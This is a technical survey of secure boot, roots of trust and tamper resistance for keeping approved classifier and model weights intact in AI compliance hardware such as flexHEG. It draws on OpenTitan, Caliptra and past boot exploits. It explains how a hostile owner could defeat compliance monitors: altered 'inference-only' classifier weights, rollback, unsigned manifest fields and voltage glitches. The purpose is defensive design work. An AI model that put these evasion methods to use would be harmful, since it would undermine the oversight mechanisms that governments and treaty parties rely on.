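# Secure boot, roots of trust and tamper-resistant enclaves for protecting fixed model weights in AI governance hardware

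## Compliance devices, fixed weights and the owner as attacker

A compliance device is a processor on or beside an AI chip that checks what the chip's operator does with it, and either reports the result to an outsider or blocks work that breaks a rule. Researchers have proposed such devices for governing AI development. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, known as accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes hardware a convenient place to apply rules, because chips are physical objects that a few companies design and manufacture, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. A government that wants to limit the size of training runs, or two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, could in principle collect their evidence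 from the chips.

Some rules require only arithmetic, such as a cap on the number of operations in a training run, and a device can check them with ordinary code. Others require judgement about messy data, such as whether a job is training a new model or running an old one. For these, the device would probably rely on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Anyone who changes the weights changes the rule that the device applies, and the device may look the same from outside. The weights therefore have to stay exactly as some authority approved them, even though the machine that holds them belongs to someone with a reason to alter them.

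### The flexHEG proposal

One of the most detailed designs is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which serves as the compliance device. This processor sits between the AI chip and outside systems, reads the data and instructions that pass between them, and signs statements about what the chip has done. An owner might use it to show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any job above a size limit that lacks a licence. Its firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware directly, determines which of these it does.

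*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report, covers the engineering. It lists the evidence that a guarantee processor might use: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its traffic with other accelerators, its built-in performance counters and its power consumption. Petrie and Aarne would like to combine several of these, so that a cheat has to falsify all of them consistently. A processor on a card in a spare expansion slot is easy to add to an existing server, but its readings pass through other components, and a skilled owner could falsify them in transit. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that forms the only route by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. An interlock can monitor or stop the flow without relying on the accelerator's internals,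 which the manufacturer usually keeps secret.

The interlock would ideally encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, at some loss of speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over its links to neighbouring chips, and 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network. By Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate, encryption would take about 11% of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3% for the chip-to-chip links and 0.5% for the network connection. They guess that developers would ordinarily regard even 1–2% of extra cost as a significant burden, or 5% where regulation demands the device, so an interlock close to the memory looks hard to sell. The network interface controller, which handles network traffic, is a better candidate, and data centre operators can already swap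 it for one from another manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising place for outsiders to start.

The secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. Without it, an owner could wire around the interlock or read secret keys off the circuit board. Opening the enclosure either leaves marks for an inspector to find or makes the device erase its keys and, in some versions, permanently disable the chip.

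A guarantee processor does not have to run a neural network. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of checking a workload, and the one they recommend for ambitious research relies on recomputation. The developer declares each mathematical operation as it runs, and the guarantee processor redoes a random sample to check the declared results. They would like the processor to match one of the 192 main compute units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip for this task. They expect the method to need substantial research, and if it runs into a major obstacle, they would switch to the easier target of classifying workloads from their general patterns, which a neural network with fixed weights could do.

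### Three sets of weights worth attacking

A workload classifier uses measurements such as power draw, memory use and communication patterns to label a workload as, for example, training or inference (running a finished model). Petrie and Aarne propose such a classifier, and also suggest running a language model locally to check logs of executed instructions for disguised work. The language model could run on dedicated secure hardware or on the monitored accelerator itself, in which case its weights would be on the same chip as the work it is checking.

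*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but in tests where nobody tried to fool them. An owner can keep reshaping a forbidden workload until the classifier passes it, though each disguise is likely to make the workload less efficient. Altering the classifier would take far fewer resources, because a weight file that returns "inference" for every input makes disguise unnecessary. The guarantee processor would then put its genuine signature on a false statement. The same file would work equally well on every other device that accepted it.

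A classifier could also screen a governed model's inputs and outputs and block requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon. This use is illustrative, and the closest match in the flexHEG reports is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, in which a model runs only on approved devices and only with its intended safeguards against misuse in place. A screening classifier could be one such safeguard. If an attacker altered the classifier's weights so that it scored every request as harmless, it would no longer block anything, but the governed model would be unchanged. The device could still truthfully report that the approved model was running with a classifier in place.

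The last set of weights is the governed model's own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts in industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked a "secure weight module" eighth in importance among its priorities. The module would store a model's weights and do all computation with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a narrow interface for inference. Its on-chip memory would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs, with fixed pathways between the two. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip executed anything outside its permitted operations.

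Gekker and colleagues worry mostly about theft. A developer's safeguards are often in the weights themselves, and a thief can remove them with relatively little further training while keeping the model's abilities. The attacker then makes the altered weight file after the theft and runs it on ordinary hardware that nobody else controls. Getting an altered file back into the module would be less valuable to the attacker but still useful, because the module might continue to attest that it is running an approved model while running a different one. The write-once store would help prevent this too, provided that the right weights were written to it in the first place.

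### Integrity first, or confidentiality first

Security engineers distinguish several properties that a protected file or device may have. Integrity means nobody has changed the data without permission. Confidentiality means nobody can read it without permission. Authenticity means the data comes from the party it is supposed to come from, and availability means the data or device works when someone needs it.

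Integrity matters more than secrecy for a compliance classifier, because a classifier that the owner can rewrite is useless. Secrecy still helps, since an owner who can read the weights can test disguises in private until one succeeds. Petrie and Aarne accept that a classifier is harder to fool when its workings are secret. But they think secrecy would be difficult to maintain against a state, and some agreements would rule it out from the start because every party has to be able to inspect the mechanism. A compliance classifier should therefore remain useful even after its weights become public, which is possible if evasion remains difficult.

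For a valuable model the order is reversed, and secrecy matters more than integrity. Once someone steals a copy, checks on the original cannot recover it, and the thief can alter the copy freely. Secrecy and integrity require different tools. Encryption keeps a file secret but does not by itself reveal every change to it, and changes to a file can be made detectable even if anyone can read it.

Authenticity matters because an intact file can still come from the wrong party. For example, an owner's replacement classifier has integrity in a narrow sense if it is copied to the device without errors.

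Availability is a harder problem, because each side can use it against the other. If the accelerator keeps working when the compliance device breaks, the owner has a reason to break it. If the accelerator stops, the rule holds, but every fault in the compliance device takes expensive hardware out of service. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a small rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues lean towards stopping the chip. In the version of flexHEG that enforces rules, the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if it had not installed a firmware update within, say, three months, so an owner could not avoid new rules by refusing updates.

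### Hashes, signatures and fuses

Every design of this kind uses the same few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. A device can therefore check several gigabytes of weights by comparing their hash with a trusted 32-byte value.

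The device must also check that the 32-byte hash came from someone with the authority to approve weights, which it can do with a digital signature. The approving authority holds a secret key and a matching public key, and uses the secret key to compute a signature over the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot use the key to make a new one. The device needs only the public key. The owner can safely read this key but must not be able to replace it, because an owner who substituted their own public key could sign any weights they liked. In flexHEG, several parties might each hold a signing key, and the device would accept an update only with enough of their signatures.

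Designers therefore keep such keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. One way is to use fuses, microscopic links in a chip that the manufacturer can each blow once to record a bit permanently. Ansari says the H100's security depends on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. These keys are part of the chip's root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code on whose correctness every later check depends. Petrie and colleagues suggest also using fuses to disable a chip, by blowing a large number of them after someone breaks into its enclosure.

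A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job to a signature, but uses one shared secret key instead of a private and public pair. The sender computes a short tag from the data and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. This is much faster than a signature, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne have each sender share a single key with all its receivers to keep traffic between accelerators fast, so one compromised device could forge messages from every sender whose key it holds. They suggest that senders periodically sign a running record of past messages with a secret key that they share with nobody.

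A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is current or that it was issued for the chip using it. O'Gara and colleagues work through a scheme, taken from earlier work by Petrie, in which a chip runs only while it holds a signed licence. The signature stops the owner from forging licences, but not from reusing an old one or copying one to another chip. Each licence therefore has a higher number than the one before, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. The licence also includes the permanent identity number of the chip it is for. Old weight files remain validly signed too, so an early version of a classifier still has a valid signature after its blind spot becomes widely known. Engineers call the rejection of such superseded versions anti-rollback.

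### An attacker who owns the device

Most work on chip security has protected the user from other people. O'Gara and colleagues point out that in compliance monitoring, the user may be the attacker. The owner controls the building and the power supply, has years to work in, and may have thousands of identical devices to practise on. Smart card designers have long dealt with hostile holders, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting the known defences to AI chips will take substantial work. A smart card uses very little power, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and has far more complicated packaging.

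What the device must withstand depends heavily on how hostile its owner is. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery, as might a company under a domestic regulator. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden, as might a state that intends to cheat on a treaty it has signed. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

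Ansari sorts attackers by their resources instead. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks or mistakes in the code that validates licences, which current techniques can in principle address. Well-resourced groups outside government could also use commercially available equipment to extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use, or to disturb its voltage while it checks a signature. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits. Ansari thinks this work is too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips, and that states pose a more serious danger in the supply chain, where one hidden change to a design reaches every chip in a production run.

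The two scales measure different things, and a designer needs both. Ansari concludes that breakable hardware is good enough if it makes cheating cost more than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and leaves evidence when a state attacks its own chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly look for traces of diversion rather than trying to make it impossible. This standard is persuasive for covert cheating, but it gives no protection in the openly adversarial case, where a government has decided to break the agreement in full view. Petrie and Aarne make the same division from the engineering side, between claims about past use, which evidence of tampering is enough to support, and promises about future use, which need a device that disables the accelerator before the attacker gets control.

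Ansari's point about scale is reassuring only where the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. Weights are data and easy to copy, so if an attacker obtains the key that signs approved weights, or finds a flaw in the code that loads them, one altered file will work on every device of that design. Security engineers call this a class break. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar problem with punishing tampering by making the accelerator's firmware unreadable once someone has opened the enclosure. The attacker needs only one clean copy of that firmware to restore all the disabled chips, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply it.

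### How far the hardware has come

Several of the parts already exist in Nvidia's H100. According to Ansari, the chip has secure boot, so it runs firmware only after verifying the manufacturer's signature. It can also produce attestation reports, which are signed statements of what the device has loaded, and it has counters that track operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. They do not protect the chip's internals from physical attack, and firmware can access the counters, which were included for debugging. Ansari rates these features the weakest basis for governance against a hostile owner, but also the cheapest.

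As of Ansari's April 2026 survey, no complete compliance device existed. The survey places flexHEG in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototype of any on-chip governance mechanism. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it only takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator, and the interlock and enclosure are harder to build. The secure weight module is further from completion because it would put something close to a full AI accelerator inside a type of protective shell that now holds fairly simple cryptographic circuits. Gekker and colleagues think the full module is probably several years from production.

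The published timetables are long and rest on some loose assumptions. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it at the frontier of AI development. This includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, which they call a rough estimate. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long an old generation of chips remains useful for frontier work after a new one comes out, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. If installed computing power grows more slowly, old chips will stay useful for longer and the estimate will rise. The estimate also counts only from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers allow 18 months to 4 years for development by leading chip firms and another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. The two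 estimates overlap, but Onni Aarne is an author of both, so they are not fully independent.

Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Even by their most optimistic estimate, if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, built-in hardware would not displace older chips until about the end of 2028. Adding parts to existing machines, or changing only their firmware, might take 2 to 4 years if integration is easy, but they are unsure that it will be. These estimates exclude the work of producing a classifier worth protecting. Petrie and Aarne note that this still requires assembling a dataset of compliant and non-compliant workloads, developing classifiers on it, and letting attackers try to fool them.

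## How secure boot checks firmware before it runs

A compliance device has to load its firmware and weights each time it starts, usually from storage that the owner can rewrite. Secure boot controls which firmware can run. A small piece of permanent code checks the first piece of replaceable firmware, which then checks the next, and so on. Each piece runs only if it passes its check. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. On a phone or server, the chain usually ends at the operating system, but on a device that relies on a classifier, it also has to cover the classifier's weights.

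### One boot, from reset to weights

Two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, have unusually detailed public documentation of the secure boot steps. OpenTitan is a complete security chip that Google and its partners have developed in public since 2019. Caliptra is a smaller block that chip makers build into their own processors. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group under the Linux Foundation, maintains Caliptra.

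After a reset, the processor starts at a fixed address in the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer builds into the chip's circuits, so nobody can change it afterwards. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the hardware at first lets the processor execute only the ROM, though it can read the firmware in storage as data.

The ROM then reads a manifest, a short header shipped with the firmware that gives its size, version, public key and signatures. As OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* points out, an attacker can sign an image with any key and put the matching public key beside it. The ROM therefore checks the manifest's key against the fuses, where many chips store a hash of the approved key to save room. In CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, *Caliptra*, the fuses hold a 48-byte hash, while a single public key of the newest type takes 2,592 bytes.

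If the key matches, the ROM uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the ROM lets the first mutable firmware run. This is the earliest code in the chain that the manufacturer can replace. It finishes setting up the chip and starts the runtime firmware, which controls the device for as long as it operates. In a compliance device, the runtime firmware would collect measurements from the AI chip, pass them to the classifier and sign the results.

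The runtime firmware checks the weights last. It reads the weight file, hashes it and compares the result with an approved value before it runs the network. A hash works on weights the same way it does on code, though neither open design mentions neural networks.

Each stage also locks what it has established before it hands over control. Caliptra's ROM blocks further writes to the recorded firmware hash, the version number and its own instruction memory, so a bug in a later stage cannot rewrite the record of an earlier one. Caliptra checks the firmware in full on a cold reset, when the chip starts with no saved state, and again when it restarts to load a firmware update. On a warm reset, it keeps the contents of its memory and does not repeat the check. A device in a data centre may run for months between full checks, and secure boot would not detect a change to its weights during that time.

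### The acceptance rule

Let *pk* be the public key in the manifest, *v* the version number, *m* the firmware and *s* the signature. The fuses hold a key hash *K* and a minimum version *N*. The boot ROM accepts the firmware only if all of these hold:

1. hash(*pk*) = *K*
2. *s* is a valid signature, under *pk*, over *v* and *m* together
3. *v* ≥ *N*

The anti-rollback check compares *v* with *N*. The signature has to cover the version number as well as the firmware, because otherwise the owner could relabel an old, flawed release with a higher number.

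Until something raises the minimum version *N*, the device accepts both the flawed release and its replacement. Manufacturers often wait to raise it until new firmware has started successfully, since a faulty update could otherwise leave the device with nothing it is allowed to run. An owner who preferred the old classifier would want to prolong that wait. In OpenTitan, the device owner's own code sends the command that raises the minimum version for the later boot stages. In a compliance device, the approved firmware should raise the minimum automatically by a deadline.

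Backup copies make it more important to store a minimum security version. OpenTitan keeps two copies of its first replaceable boot stage and starts with the one that has the higher security version. If that copy fails its signature check, the ROM tries the other. This protects against a failed update, but an owner could deliberately damage the newer copy to make the chip fall back to the older one. Only the stored minimum limits how old that copy can be.

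Fuses also limit how often the minimum can rise, because a common method is to blow one more fuse for each new security version. Caliptra sets aside 128 bits for its firmware counter. At one bit per version, they would last a little over ten years if the authority raised the minimum every month, or 32 years if it did so every quarter. Releases that fix no security problem can keep the same security version.

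Caliptra has a fuse that turns off the version check. Its ROM includes the fuse's state in the measurements it records, so an outsider who asks for evidence can tell whether the check is off. A compliance device would do better to leave this option out.

### Tying the weights to the firmware

An authority could sign the firmware and the weights separately, but the owner could then pair any signed firmware with any signed weights. If three firmware releases and four weight files all have valid signatures and acceptable version numbers, the owner can choose among twelve pairs, of which the authority may have tested four. In one of the other eight, the firmware might scale inputs differently from how they were scaled when the classifier was trained. The classifier might then label everything as inference, which would make the device useless even though both signatures are valid.

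Signing a single manifest that lists everything that has to go together can prevent anyone from combining parts of different releases. Caliptra already does this for its own firmware. Its signed header contains a hash of a table of contents, which contains a hash of each firmware image. The ROM checks signatures only on the header, because a change to any image would change its hash, and therefore the table's hash and the header. The designers chose this arrangement to reduce the number of signature checks at boot, but it also prevents images from different releases from being mixed.

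A manifest for a compliance device could contain:

- the hash and version of the runtime firmware
- the hash of the policy, meaning the settings that turn the classifier's output into an action
- the root hash of the weights, a single value computed from hashes of all the blocks in the file
- the version of the whole set, and any limits on which devices may use it

The policy needs as much protection as the weights. If the classifier gives a 97% probability that a job is training, a device with a 95% threshold will report it and a device with a 99% threshold will not. An owner who could edit the threshold could therefore avoid a report without changing the weights. With a shared manifest, the authority can still change the threshold easily by signing a new manifest of a few kilobytes, and the weight file on the device stays the same.

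Caliptra's newer version comes close to supporting this. CHIPS Alliance's architecture specification, *Caliptra*, describes a mode in which Caliptra authenticates a manifest for the whole chip. A second controller then fetches the remaining firmware and data, which could include weights, and submits each item to Caliptra for authorisation. The manifest has its own version counter in fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, so an authority could withdraw old weights without using up the counter for Caliptra's firmware. In the simpler mode, Caliptra only records what the rest of the chip loads and does not block it.

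OpenTitan lets the signer limit a manifest to particular devices by including a device's identity number or life-cycle state in the signed data. During the check, the ROM reads these values from its own hardware instead of the manifest. A manifest for one device therefore fails on every other, even if the owner copies it exactly.

Caliptra also derives a series of secret keys, one for each security version. Firmware can compute the key for its own version and earlier ones, but not later ones. If the device encrypted each weight file under the key for the current version, older firmware could not decrypt it. Newer firmware could still decrypt older weight files, so the keys could supplement the manifest but not replace it.

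Size is the main obstacle to treating weights like firmware. Caliptra copies firmware into its own memory before checking it, so nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. Several gigabytes of weights will not fit there, so they have to go into larger memory outside the root of trust, where the owner may be able to change them after they pass the hash check.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra compared

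The two designs divide the work differently, as their current specifications show.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip, or a block in a larger one | Block inside a larger chip |
| In ROM | Code that checks the next stage, which the manufacturer can update | Code that checks all of Caliptra's firmware and derives the device's identity keys |
| In fuses or other one-time memory | Four key slots for each of two signature types, each blank, provisioned or revoked | Hash of the manufacturer's key lists, revocation bits, version counter, scrambled device secret |
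| Life-cycle states | Test, development, production, return to manufacturer | Unprovisioned, manufacturing, production |
| Debug access | Depends on the life-cycle state; closed in production | Closed in production; a signed request can reopen it after the chip clears its secrets |
| Signatures | ECDSA P-256 with SLH-DSA in the shipping chip, or with ML-DSA-87 in the newer specification | ECDSA P-384 with either LMS or ML-DSA-87 |

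For governance, the largest difference is what the owner may sign. OpenTitan distinguishes the "silicon creator", which sets up the chip at manufacture, from the "silicon owner", which can change. The creator signs the first replaceable stage and the owner signs everything after it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this as an advantage because owners control their own update schedule. But if the operator of an AI data centre were the silicon owner, the chip would accept any classifier the operator had signed. To prevent this, the approving authority would have to be the silicon owner itself and make sure that the operator could not trigger a transfer of ownership.

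Caliptra requires two signatures on its firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the owner. The owner could therefore refuse an update but could not replace the firmware without the manufacturer's signature. The flexHEG proposal would block an accelerator whose firmware is out of date, so an owner who refused an update would lose use of the accelerator.

Attackers can also get in through debug ports, which engineers need for finding faults and which can expose or change almost anything inside a chip. To reopen a debug port on a production chip, Caliptra sends out its identity number and a fresh random number. The requester must return both with valid signatures, so a recorded reply can't be reused on that chip or any other. Caliptra then clears its secrets before the port opens, and only a cold boot can lock the port again. An attacker who got this far could run altered weights but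 could not sign the results as the genuine device.

An OpenTitan chip in the return state accepts test and development keys as well as production keys, so that the manufacturer can diagnose faults. A chip in a compliance device should enter this state only after the authority approves and the device's keys are erased.

The designs also handle a stolen signing key differently. Caliptra can blow a fuse to revoke the key and move to the next one on its list. OpenTitan has spare key slots, but according to its documentation, they protect only chips made after the theft is discovered.

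Both designs pair an older type of signature with one meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key behind an ECDSA signature, and the code in a boot ROM cannot be changed after manufacture to use a new method. Because both signatures are required, an attacker has to break both. SLH-DSA and LMS rely only on hash functions, while ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newer signatures are larger, but their size hardly matters beside gigabytes of weights. In Caliptra, an ECDSA signature takes 96 bytes, an LMS signature 1,620 and an ML-DSA signature 4,627.

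OpenTitan's first chip, made by Nuvoton, is now in Chromebooks. In March 2026, Google expected the chip to reach its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second version with ML-DSA. It is harder to tell where Caliptra is used, because it is built into other companies' products. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* quotes Google as saying that it was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to add it to theirs, including GPUs. The quote is evidence of Google's plans, but does not show which products contain Caliptra.

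Neither design was built for quite the same attacker that a compliance device faces. Caliptra's threat model includes an expert with full access to the outside of the chip, but excludes attacks that involve opening the package. Its designers also warn that a reasonably skilled attacker can get around a separate security chip by tapping the wires to its storage. A compliance device on an add-on card would have this weakness, but building it into the accelerator would make it harder to bypass.

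### What Nvidia has made public

Nvidia has not published a comparable boot specification for its data-centre GPUs, but its open-source Linux driver shows part of the process. On the H100 and related GPUs, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. A second controller manages the rest of the GPU. The driver passes the second controller's firmware to the first, along with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the second controller starts only if the first accepts them. Nvidia's multi-GPU server boards also have separate root-of-trust chips that check the firmware of the GPUs and other components.

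Outsiders cannot inspect the boot ROM or the complete list of fuses, and they have little way to judge how Nvidia handles old firmware versions and debug access. Nvidia has worked on Caliptra with AMD, Google, Microsoft and Marvell, but this does not show that any Nvidia GPU boots through it.

Secrecy matters because a government relying on a GPU's secure boot would have to trust what Nvidia says about much of it. Secure boot also prevents anyone from adding a compliance function without Nvidia's help, since, as Petrie and Aarne note, firmware changes would need the manufacturer's signature. They add that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, so a company other than Nvidia might cooperate.

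### Failures that need no physical fault

An attacker can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature. In the cases below, the mistake was in the design, the code or the keys, so an attacker didn't need to disturb the chip.

In 2018 Kate Temkin disclosed Fusée Gelée, a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, and of earlier Tegra chips. The ROM's recovery mode accepted data over USB but did not properly limit the length of one kind of request, so a connected computer could overwrite the ROM's working memory and take control before any signature check. Nvidia had provided a way to correct ROM code through fuses, but those fuses were locked during manufacturing, so Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions already sold.

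A year later, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a similar problem in Apple's boot ROM, where the USB recovery code kept using memory after releasing it. The flaw affected iPhones from the 4S to the X and other devices with the same chip generations. Apple fixed it in later chips but could not repair the old ones. An attacker had to connect to the device and repeat the attack after every restart. These requirements reassure phone owners worried about thieves, but they don't hinder the owner of a compliance device, who can do both at any time.

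Both bugs were in code that handled outside input, so a boot ROM should accept as little input as possible. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, which covers versions built into larger chips, describes a ROM split into two parts. One part is unchangeable and kept simple, while the other can be corrected with signed patches through one-time programmable memory. Caliptra's ROM is written largely in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors of this type. Some bugs will remain, and those in the unchangeable part cannot be fixed.

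PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in 2024, let attackers bypass secure boot without exploiting a software bug. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to computer makers, had included a test key in its sample code, with a certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace the key, but many did not, and its private half later leaked. Because the key sat at the top of the secure boot hierarchy, anyone with the private half could authorise their own boot software. The problem affected hundreds of models, including machines from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. Manufacturers could replace the key with a firmware update, but each had to prepare one for every affected model and persuade customers to install it.

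The chip itself should refuse test keys once it enters production, as OpenTitan's does, because a warning in a certificate is not enough. It should also refuse test code. Caliptra's developers supply a "fake ROM" that skips the firmware signature check to save time in simulation, and a setting can enable it in the production state. An inspector would want proof that no finished device contains it.

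AMD processors accept microcode patches, which are small updates that change how the processor carries out instructions. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in February 2025 that AMD had used an insecure hash to validate these patches, a flaw now listed as CVE-2024-56161. Each patch carries a public key, and the processor compares a hash of this key with a built-in value. AMD computed the hash with a function designed for message authentication codes. That function is safe only while its own key stays secret, but AMD used an example key from a published American standard. Google's researchers could therefore construct a different public key with the same hash and sign patches that the processor accepted.

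The flaw affected several generations of AMD's Zen processors, including server models. AMD could fix it with an update that replaced the hash and ran before the main processor cores could load a malicious patch. The attack needed administrator rights, which an owner has. Comparing a key's hash with a fixed value is safe only if nobody can find a second key with the same hash, so designers should use a standard hash function made for this purpose, never one designed for something else.

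Microcode can also expose secret keys. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Ermolov used arbitrary microcode to extract a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. The key was stored in fuses. Fuses are permanent, which stops an attacker from replacing a public key but also means that no update can replace a leaked secret key.

Server boards have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that can restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw in how its controllers checked their own updates. A table inside the uploaded file determined which parts the controller hashed. An attacker could move the signed content elsewhere in the file, point the table at it so that the signature check still passed, and put malicious code where the controller would run it. In September 2025 the security firm Binarly showed that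 the fix was incomplete and found a second flaw of the same type. Supermicro issued further updates.

This recent case affects equipment from a large supplier of AI servers. The signature algorithm worked, but the attacker chose which data it checked. A signed manifest for weights could fail the same way if the device took the file's location or length from unsigned data. OpenTitan avoids the problem by signing everything from the end of the signature field to the end of the image.

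An early compliance device might well use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures by loading a file called a bitstream. In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published Starbleed, an attack on the encrypted bitstreams of Xilinx's 7-series and Virtex-6 chips. These chips decrypted a bitstream and carried out its commands as it arrived, before checking that it was authentic. An attacker could alter the encrypted file so that the chip stored some of the decrypted contents where the attacker could read them after a reset.

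The key for the authenticity check was inside the encrypted bitstream, so attackers who could decrypt the bitstream could also produce altered versions that passed the check. The flaw was in the silicon, so Xilinx could not fix it in existing chips, but its newer families do not have it. A device should authenticate the whole bitstream before it acts on any part of it, and authentication should not depend on the bitstream staying secret.

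### What formal verification has proved

Nobody can correct a boot ROM after manufacture, so it is an obvious candidate for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, not only the inputs that someone tests. Boot code is also short, so it is more practical to verify than an operating system.

In 2018 Byron Cook and colleagues at Amazon reported a proof that the code that runs first at boot in the company's data centres was memory-safe, meaning that no input could make it read or write outside its allotted memory. Such a proof would rule out the type of error behind Fusée Gelée. Zhe Tao and colleagues went further in 2021 with DICE*, a program that gives a device an identity based on the code it has booted. They proved that it follows its specification and does not leak secrets through certain differences in timing. Their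 proof assumes that the hardware and some chip-specific code work correctly.

Most of the evidence for the two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, comes from testing and security reviews. OpenTitan's documentation describes the unchangeable part of its ROM as guaranteed to be fully verified and free of bugs, which is best read as a goal. Google reports running more than 40,000 tests every night with coverage above 90%, which is a high standard for commercial hardware but does not prove that the design has no bugs. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a laboratory search for vulnerabilities in the finished chip, carried out with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project. For Caliptra, Microsoft commissioned a two-month security review of the design from NCC Group (2023). Such reviews find real mistakes, but they cannot show that none are left, and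 this one predates Caliptra 2.1.

Even a complete proof covers only the property in its specification. Memory safety would not have prevented PKfail, where correct code trusted the wrong key. It also would not have exposed AMD's choice of hash, because a program can compute an unsuitable function correctly. A proof could have caught the flaw in Supermicro's checker only if the specification required the checker to hash the same bytes that later run. These proofs also assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly, and an owner with physical access to the device can interfere with that.

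## How fault injection makes a chip skip a check

A processor computes correctly only while its voltage, clock, temperature and electromagnetic surroundings stay within its design limits. Fault injection briefly pushes one of these outside its limits, so that the chip makes a mistake but keeps running. With good timing, an attacker can make a chip accept firmware with an invalid signature, even if the boot code has no bugs and nobody has stolen a key.

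### How a dip in voltage becomes a wrong decision

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. During each step, electrical signals travel through a series of transistors, and at the next clock tick small storage cells capture whatever has arrived. A lower voltage makes the transistors switch more slowly, so a signal may arrive late and the cells may capture an old or unfinished value. An early clock tick has the same effect. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces stray currents in the wiring beneath the coil, and a laser shone through the back of the chip can switch a few transistors.

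If the wrong value is data, the program continues with a wrong number, but if it is an instruction, the processor may run a different, harmless one instead, which in effect skips the original. Boot code usually ends its signature check with a conditional branch, an instruction that jumps to an error routine if the check has failed. A processor that skips this branch starts the firmware even though the check failed.

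Petrie and Aarne call a voltage glitch during this check the most common physical attack on secure boot. One wrong decision gives the attacker control of everything that loads afterwards. The check also comes at nearly the same time after every reset, and an attacker who fails can restart the chip and try again. Short code is not much safer than long code. Keysight, which tests chips, reports in its *Security Highlight* (2025) that in simulations, 20 lines of C often contain about 20 opportunities for a damaging fault.

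### AMD's Secure Processor

The AMD Secure Processor is a small core inside AMD's chips that starts before the main cores and serves as their root of trust. Its boot ROM reads a public key from replaceable storage and compares the key's hash with a value in the ROM. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) put their own key in storage and briefly lowered the voltage during this comparison. When the fault worked, the chip accepted their key. Every later signature check passed without another fault because they had signed the firmware with it.

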